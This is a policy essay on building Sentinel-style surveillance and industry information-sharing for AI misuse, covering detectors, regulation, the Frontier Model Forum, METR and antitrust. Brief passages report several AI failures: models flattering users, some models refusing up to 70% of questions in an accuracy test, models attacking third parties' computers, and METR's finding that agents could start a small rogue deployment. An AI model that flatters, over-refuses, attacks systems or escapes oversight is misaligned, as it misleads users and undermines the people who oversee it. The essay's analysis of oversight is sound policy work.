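The FDA also collects reports of suspected side effects from patients, health professionals and drug companies. It kept reports about drugs in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) until March 2026, when it moved them to a new Adverse Event Monitoring System. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* analyses more than 32 million reports.

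These reports can alert the FDA to a danger that nobody thought to look for, but they can't show how common it is, as *Gastrointestinal toxicity of targeted cancer therapies in the United States* notes. Suppose drug A has 300 reports of liver damage among three million users, and drug B has 100 among 200,000. That is 100 reports per million users of A and 500 per million users of B, but the database doesn't include the numbers of users. It also misses unreported cases, and reports may rise after a newspaper story even if the drug is no more dangerous than before.

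The two systems therefore work best together. The FDA's investigation of GLP-1 drugs, for example, began with reports and then relied on pooled trials and Sentinel's records for an answer.

### Why a billion records may not be enough

From 2016 through 2024, the FDA judged Sentinel's main analysis system insufficient for 333 of 579 known safety concerns, or 58%. The Sentinel Operations Center lists why the system was insufficient for concerns from 2022 to 2024, leaving out some about pregnancy. The most common reason, in 60 cases, was a lack of clinical details such as laboratory results. In 43 cases the standard billing codes couldn't identify the condition well enough, and in 25 the records didn't follow patients for long enough, often because the suspected harm was cancer. Having too few patients was the reason in only three cases.

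A regulator would first have to define a harm that can be detected in conversation logs. AI developers have enormous numbers of conversations to study, but Sentinel's experience suggests that the quantity of data won't be the main difficulty.

### Designing the AI query

The table adapts the alosetron study to one type of AI misuse, in which a model helps someone break into a computer system without permission.

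| Part of the study | Alosetron | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Starting the drug | A conversation with a particular version of a model and its safeguards |
| Outcome | A diagnosis of ischemic colitis | The model gives usable help with a break-in |
| Denominator | Patients, or their time on treatment | Conversations, or active accounts |
| Comparison group | Women starting eluxadoline | Similar users of another model, or of the previous version |

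The exposure has to include the safeguards because the same model may refuse a request in a chat app but answer it in a business product with different filters. That product may come from a deployer, a company that builds its service on a developer's model. Each log entry would need to identify the model, its filters and any tools it could use.

To measure the outcome, the regulator has to count requests separately from answers. Suppose people try to misuse model A 1,000 times and it helps with ten of those attempts, while they try to misuse model B 100 times and it helps with 50. A count of attempts would make A look ten times worse, although B helped in five times as many cases. Counting attempts is still useful because it shows what criminals want, but the regulator also needs to count answers to see whether the safeguards work.

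Rates per conversation can be hard to compare because conversations vary greatly in length. An agent might do in one overnight session what would have taken a person 20 separate chats. If one developer counts that as one conversation and another counts it as 20, their rates could differ twentyfold for identical behavior. A regulator could avoid this by setting a standard unit, such as an hour of agent activity, and by comparing coding agents only with other coding agents.

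Finding a fair comparison group is difficult because people choose their models. A company that sells to security researchers will have more conversations about hacking than one that sells to schools, even if its model is equally safe. Sentinel's analysts have the same problem because doctors choose which patients get which drug. Unlike insurers, AI developers can give an update to a random half of users for a week, and any large difference between the halves would then be due to the update. This works only within one company, so a regulator comparing rivals would still have to adjust for their different customers.

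### Three developers with different detectors

Suppose three developers run this query. Each uses its own classifier, a program that labels conversations, to find cases in which its model helped with a break-in. The rate each one reports is:

reported rate = true rate × share of cases detected + false alarms

All rates are per million conversations.

| Developer | True rate | Share detected | False alarms | Reported rate |
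|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 90% | 5 | 41 |
| B | 60 | 50% | 5 | 35 |
| C | 80 | 25% | 5 | 25 |

The reported order is the reverse of the true one. Developer C has the most misuse but appears safest because it misses three-quarters of its cases. If C bought a better detector, its reported rate would rise, so a regulator that rewarded low reported rates would discourage developers from looking for misuse.

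The assumption about false alarms is also optimistic. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms per million conversations, more than the true cases at any of these companies.

A regulator can correct the figures if it knows how well each classifier works. It could plant 200 artificial examples of misuse in each developer's logs and count how many the classifier finds, then have experts read a sample of flagged conversations to estimate how many are false alarms. For C, it would subtract the 5 false alarms from 25 and divide by 0.25, the share of misuse the classifier finds, which gives the true rate of 80.

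The correction is much less precise for a weak detector. If C's classifier found 50 of the 200 planted examples, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from 19% to 31%, and the corrected rate could be from about 65 to 105. For A, which would find about 180, the range is only about 38 to 42. Planted examples may also be easier to spot than the work of real criminals, who try to hide it. In that case the corrected rates would all be too low.

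Sentinel reduces this problem by sending every partner the same program. An AI regulator could send every developer the same classifier, but it would still have to check the classifier at each company. The Sentinel Operations Center describes a method for identifying a rare brain infection from insurance claims, in which about 90% of the flagged cases were correct. The FDA wanted to study the infection in people with multiple sclerosis, and it considered the method insufficient unless someone developed it in those patients or checked their medical charts. Similarly, a classifier trained on one company's chats might do badly on another company's coding sessions.

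### The companies hold the logs

Sentinel's data come from insurers, health systems and academic medical centers, according to the Sentinel Initiative, and none of these organizations makes the drugs under study. An insurer records a hospital visit because it has to pay the bill, and it has little reason to hide a side effect of another company's drug.

The biggest obstacle to an AI version of Sentinel is that developers and deployers hold most AI usage logs, and their own products would be under study. A regulator that asked developers to search their own logs would be in much the same position as the FDA in 2003, when drug companies searched their own trials and sent the agency answers it could not compare.

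One solution is for an independent organisation to run the program inside each developer's systems, with enough access to confirm that no logs are missing. Another is to use companies that handle many developers' models. OpenRouter, for example, is a marketplace through which programmers send requests to models from different companies, so it could apply one detector to all of them. But its customers aren't typical, since programming accounts for 58% of the text its models process, according to research summarised in *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026).

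The network could also use independent records of harm, but these are hard to connect to a model. An insurer's file contains both the prescription and the later hospital visit. A developer's log may contain a fraudulent email written by a model, but the victim's loss appears only in a bank's records, and the bank doesn't know which model wrote the email, if any. Until someone can link the two records, the network could count dangerous answers much more reliably than the harm they cause.

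Hacking by AI agents may be an exception, because the victim sometimes keeps good records of the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's system before OpenAI had traced it. If victims reported the time and technical details of attacks to the network, developers could search their logs for matching activity.

### Private conversations and missing ones

Returning only totals would protect most users' privacy. But even Sentinel doesn't rely entirely on totals, since the FDA can examine individual patients' medical histories when an alert needs checking. People reviewing AI models would also have to read some conversations to find false alarms, and users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. Removing account names would not protect users whose messages identify them.

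If developer A had 100 million conversations, its classifier would flag 4,100. Reviewers could estimate the share of false alarms to within about five percentage points by reading a random sample of only 200. They could read the sample on the developer's computers without taking copies. Some business customers don't allow developers to keep their conversations, so for them the classifier would have to run during the conversation and save only a count.

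Open-weight models are a more serious gap. A company that hosts one for customers may keep logs, but someone who downloads the model and runs it on their own computer leaves no central record. This could make the network's results misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose criminals misuse closed models 1,000 times a month, and 400 of those cases move to downloaded open models after developers improve their filters. The network's data would show a 40% fall in misuse, even though the total hadn't changed.

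Frequent updates are less of a problem for monitoring popular models, because these generate data quickly. A regulator with perfect detectors would need about two million conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 40 cases per million conversations from one of 60. A widely used chatbot could supply that many very quickly. But the calculation assumes that cases are independent, and a single criminal could produce hundreds of them, so analysts should also count the accounts involved.

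Harms that develop slowly are much harder to study. If a chatbot gradually makes some users more isolated, the damage may take a year to appear, and by then those users may have talked to five versions of the model. Sentinel's analysts also face long delays when they study cancer, but the drug itself stays the same.

### What governments collect now

Existing rules for reporting AI incidents resemble the FDA's side-effect reports more than Sentinel. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

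California's SB 53 covers a narrower set of events, such as injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. Developers must report these events by the usual deadline, and must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. The public can also send reports to the office, which could reveal incidents that developers missed or chose not to report.

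Neither law requires developers to report how many conversations users have with their models, so officials won't be able to calculate incident rates. A developer with ten incidents and a billion users may be safer than one with two incidents and a million users. Regulators could fix this cheaply by requiring each developer to report monthly usage totals by model version and product type.

Public databases have the same gap. Editors of the AI Incident Database gather cases largely from news reports, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) searches the news automatically. Both are useful for finding new kinds of harm, but journalists write more about famous companies than obscure ones and can't report misuse that nobody notices.

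The American government has one new program that pools information from AI developers and other companies. Executive Order 14409 directed officials to form a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws that attackers can exploit. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for these flaws, confirm them and help distribute repairs. The White House launched it in July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle. It brings AI developers together with providers of essential services to share what they find and avoid duplicating work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

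Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. At its launch, the administration had not explained which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. Ropes & Gray warns that a court might order participants to hand over what they shared. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information offers some protection against lawsuits, but only for the kinds of information it covers.

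Another difference is that the clearinghouse pools information about software flaws, many of them found by AI. A Sentinel for AI would need to count how often models help criminals or attack people, and the order gives the clearinghouse no role in that. The clearinghouse could still be a good place to start. If its members include banks and hospitals as well as developers, it already connects some of the organisations that suffer attacks with the companies whose logs might show how they happened.

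Britain's AI Security Institute has tried another approach that doesn't depend on developers' logs. Stein, a researcher there, studied 177,436 tools that AI agents can use, such as programs for sending email or moving money. The tools were in public collections between November 2024 and February 2026 and use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that let an agent change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use over that period. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads.

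This method can give early warning. An unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own. Because anyone can connect these tools to an open-weight model, the data also cover some activity that no developer can see.

But Stein measured use by downloads, which were available for about a quarter of the tools, and could not observe whether agents used the tools after download. The study also excludes tools that companies keep private. It therefore provides a rough measure of use but no count of harms, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. Financial regulators may be able to count harms in their own industry. As part of the project, Stein tracked payment tools in a trial with the British government's financial authorities, which could compare the growth of these tools with reports of fraud or mistaken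 transfers.

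## Could firms pool safety information without a regulator?

AI developers could also tell one another what goes wrong without going through a government body. Companies in other industries do this, sometimes with good results, but the most successful schemes have had close support from a regulator.

### When it pays to warn a rival

Suppose developers A and B have each found a different flaw that affects both companies' models. Each company would avoid $10 million in expected losses if it learned of the other's discovery in time, but would lose $4 million if it disclosed its own, through bad publicity, lawsuits or the loss of a technical lead. The table shows each company's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

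| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A: +6, B: +6 | A: −4, B: +10 |
| A stays silent | A: +10, B: −4 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Whatever B does, A is $4 million better off not sharing, and the same is true for B. So neither firm shares, even though both would be better off if both did.

Firms can have a reason to share safety information voluntarily when an accident at one would hurt the others. If an accident at firm B would also cost firm A $5 million, because frightened customers and politicians would blame the whole industry, A gains by warning B even if it hears nothing in return. If B's customers would move to A instead, A loses by warning B.

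Anonymity and legal protection make disclosure cheaper. If they cut firm A's cost of disclosing from $4 million to $1 million, A gains by sharing even when its expected loss from an accident at firm B is only $2 million. But if A has no stake in B's safety, it does better by staying silent as long as disclosure costs anything.

Reciprocity can work without a shared fear, because companies that expect to trade many warnings can stop dealing with one that keeps quiet. Suppose a company saves $4 million once by withholding a flaw, but loses $6 million in every later round if it is cut off. If its rival always notices, sharing pays as long as the exchange has at least a 40% chance of continuing after each round. But a company that hides a flaw looks just like one that found nothing, so its rival may not notice. If the chance of continuing is 50%, sharing pays only if the rival catches at least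 two-thirds of the omissions. Anonymity makes omissions even harder to catch, unless a trusted intermediary knows who contributed what.

### Four industries that share

Airlines, nuclear plant operators, banks and drug companies all have schemes for pooling information. Banks use an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), an organisation that passes warnings about cyberattacks between companies in one industry.

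| Scheme | Who runs it | Who sees the raw data | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) | A board of government and industry representatives, with the nonprofit MITRE handling the data | MITRE; airlines and the regulator get combined results | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | The nuclear operators, who fund it | INPO's inspectors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
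| Financial Services ISAC | A nonprofit that its members fund | Members see what others send, sometimes without the sender's name | Banking regulators |
| TransCelerate's trial data pool | A nonprofit that drug companies fund | Participating companies, without patients' names | FDA and its foreign counterparts |

ASIAS, which the FAA launched in 2007, combines data from aircraft recorders with voluntary reports from pilots and other staff. It covers nearly all American airline flights. In one early study, the pooled data showed that planes from several airlines were setting off terrain warnings in the same places near San Francisco. With only its own data, an airline might have blamed its pilots. The FAA instead changed some routes.

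Airlines and their staff take part because the FAA generally promises not to punish them for what they report, with exceptions for crimes and deliberate violations. That promise is valuable only because the FAA could otherwise punish them. The risk of dying on an American airline flight fell by about 83% in the decade to 2008, but ASIAS can't have caused much of that drop because it began near the end of the period.

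Collecting data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 15,214 occasions in just over three years when airliners and helicopters had come close together near the airport. In 85 cases they had been less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA could have done the same analysis before the crash.

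Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect every American plant, rate it, and tell the other operators about equipment failures and mistakes. INPO shares the ratings with the heads of the companies but not the public, and the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account. Emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its rules during those years, so INPO's share of the improvement is unclear.

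Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident might have closed every company's reactors. The operators also had little to lose by helping one another, since most of them were local monopolies. AI developers share a reputation too, but they compete for customers, so they have more to lose by helping one another.

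Even INPO needed the regulator. It spent years pressing the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, with little success. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing report, and its top executives soon left. INPO knew about the poor management first, but its criticism had much more effect after the NRC shut the plant.

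Cyber sharing works best when firms face the same attackers. When attackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic in 2012 and 2013, the banks exchanged technical details through their ISAC, so those hit later could prepare. But such schemes can depend heavily on a few major contributors. The number of signs of attacks shared through the Department of Homeland Security's system fell 93% from 2020 to 2022, largely because one major contributor had stopped sharing, according to the department's inspector general.

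Drug companies pool much less safety information than they could. Ten of them founded TransCelerate in 2012, and its members share records of trial patients who received a placebo or standard treatment. These records help a company judge whether, say, three heart attacks in its trial are more than it should expect. The pool leaves out patients who received the companies' experimental drugs, so it can't reveal a side effect shared by a class of drugs. Companies could not have found the suicide risk of antidepressants in a pool like this, because it would have left out the patients who took the antidepressants being tested.

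### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest equivalent in AI. It is an industry-supported nonprofit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June. All the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

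- Flaws in models, including jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).
- Threats, such as people trying to break into or manipulate a model.
- Dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons or cyberattacks and a model's ability to act by itself.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used it to prepare test data and guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gave no figures for how many flaws members had shared or fixed. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter notes in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether the Forum can penalise a member for withholding information.

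Jailbreaks are well suited to voluntary sharing. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, a developer that has already fixed its own model loses little by passing it on, and the recipient can test it within minutes. A developer has much more to lose by admitting that its model attacked a third party's computers, as three members' models did in the summer of 2026. Members may have warned one another privately about those breaches, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

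The Frontier Model Forum (2026) considers the existing protections too weak, and in a May brief it called for clearer frameworks to encourage responsible sharing. It also described how developers might voluntarily brief officials on a new capability or on early findings from their own red-teaming. Such briefings could help a testing institute a great deal, but the developer decides whether they happen.

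### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

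Anthropic also found that every model it studied from both companies, except o3, flattered users to some degree. This is evidence of a shared fault, and the exception suggests that something in o3's training helped. A company testing only its own models would have had less reason to look for that remedy. Each company also learned how its models performed on tests it had not designed, which can expose faults its own staff never thought to measure.

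The exercise covered only two companies and models already on sale, and it needed each company's permission. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said that access for safety testing would continue. Because each company controls access to its own models, either can end the comparison whenever it becomes inconvenient.

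### METR sees inside four companies

In February and March 2026 the nonprofit METR assessed how four competitors used AI agents inside their own organisations. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them.
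- METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could publish.
- No company could veto the public report, though all four saw a draft a week before its planned publication.
- Until it had approved any of its non-public information for the report, a company could leave without METR telling anyone.

METR examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

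No developer could have done this, because its rivals would not have shown it their unreleased models or their monitoring. METR also looked at whole companies at a chosen date without waiting for a product launch, which matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it, as the summer's breaches showed.

Under METR's terms, a reader can't know whether a fifth company joined and left after an embarrassing result. METR let companies remove information about themselves, and flagged a removal only when it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor central to the assessment. METR says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that it has accepted free model access and computing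 tokens from several of them.

METR's rules also limit pooling among its own staff. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Staff share methods, tasks and software more widely, so they can reuse an improved test on another developer's model, but a colleague may never hear about the odd behavior that inspired it.

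### Who chooses the auditor?

A tester that relies on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a federal body to remove that incentive, mainly by assigning auditors to developers. The body would also accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and collect fees from developers that opted in. It would be separate from Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.

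Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want private auditors under government supervision partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise. Neutral assignment deals well with auditors' conflicts of interest, but it doesn't by itself pool their findings. If ten auditors each examined one developer, each might find what looks like an isolated oddity. The clearinghouse would also need to collect the findings, use one set of definitions, and have staff look for patterns. Developers with the most to hide can stay out as long as joining is optional.

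Developers have agreed to a weaker measure than the clearinghouse. The six companies behind September's White House accord will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). This is better than having no auditors, but it keeps the commercial relationship between developer and auditor that the clearinghouse would end.

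Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes an approach with less government involvement, in which an independent nonprofit would run a common fund with input from industry and civil society. The fund would support only assessors with a record of red-teaming and good security.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). People familiar with the plan said the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

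The planned AI safety organisation would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners haven't decided whether it should run tests itself or how it would divide that work with the government's testing centre, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside its first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear that it could become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its standards.

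Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies are modelling their planned authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is a poor precedent for doing without the government, because the law requires most brokers to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. A similar body without this legal backing would have to persuade its members to accept its judgments.

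### The antitrust problem

Competitors that cooperate on safety may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a lawsuit can collect three times their losses. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output almost automatically. For most other cooperation, they weigh the effects on competition under the "rule of reason".

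Telling a rival about a jailbreak carries fairly low antitrust risk, because it helps the rival improve its product. Offering to delay a model until March if the rival does the same is much riskier, even if both companies sincerely fear the models. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

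This risk became real in September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that such a deal could harm paying subscribers. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including one in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver. A lawsuit like this may make company lawyers nervous about harmless exchanges of information too.

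Members of both parties in Congress have tried to protect information sharing. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered in the House, would exempt companies that exchange information about AI security risks in good faith and only for security purposes. It would also cover exchanges meant to coordinate delays to reduce those risks, which is far more controversial. According to the Congressional Record, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks offered an amendment to the Senate's defence bill on sharing information about threats and security risks. Google and Health-ISAC, which shares cyber warnings among health organisations, backed the senators' related CATS Act in a release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026). In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence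 bill earlier in the year.

Antitrust officials are suspicious of anything broader. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to limit development together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration dismissed their request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

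Companies may not need an exemption just to exchange warnings. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Several protections already exist:

- In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.
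- A 2015 law exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators, the technical signs of an attack, though Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025.
- Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit their liability to customers' actual losses.
- The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and state whether it intends to sue.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prefer this last approach. They oppose a new exemption but would welcome guidance. One asks for prompt answers to companies' requests, but warns that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The experts are anonymous and the Chamber chose them, so their answers aren't a survey of the profession. Still, their view seems right for flaws and incidents, which companies can describe without discussing prices, customers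 or release dates.

A regulator avoids much of this problem. If five developers each report a flaw to a government institute, they haven't made any agreement with one another. An independent nonprofit can receive the reports in the same way, as long as developers don't use it to share commercial plans.

### Where an industry can manage alone

Companies can probably pool information about outside attackers without a regulator. They all want to stop the attackers, each company can test the warnings it receives, and even an incomplete list of jailbreaks is useful. Bank ISACs and the Frontier Model Forum are both examples of this kind of pooling.

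Information about a company's own failures is different because the most valuable items are also the most embarrassing. Suppose each of the Forum's six members finds 20 flaws a year and shares all but the worst two. The Forum would receive 108 of the 120 flaws, or 90%, but would miss the ones that mattered most. Nobody could calculate a reliable failure rate from this pool, or conclude that a danger was absent just because no member had reported it.

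Another gap is that the Forum's six members do not include xAI or the leading Chinese developers. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, but a developer can still refuse, or take warnings without giving any. An industry body can expel a member that behaves badly, but it then stops receiving information from the company it most needs to watch. It also can't make that company run a new test or withdraw a model.

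A government can help without taking over the pool. If the law makes a company report a serious incident to officials within 15 days, as California's usually does, the company has less to gain by hiding the incident from its rivals. In the earlier example, suppose the required report causes $3 million of the $4 million in damage. Warning the rival then costs the company only $1 million more, so it will give the warning even if an accident at the rival would cost it only $2 million.
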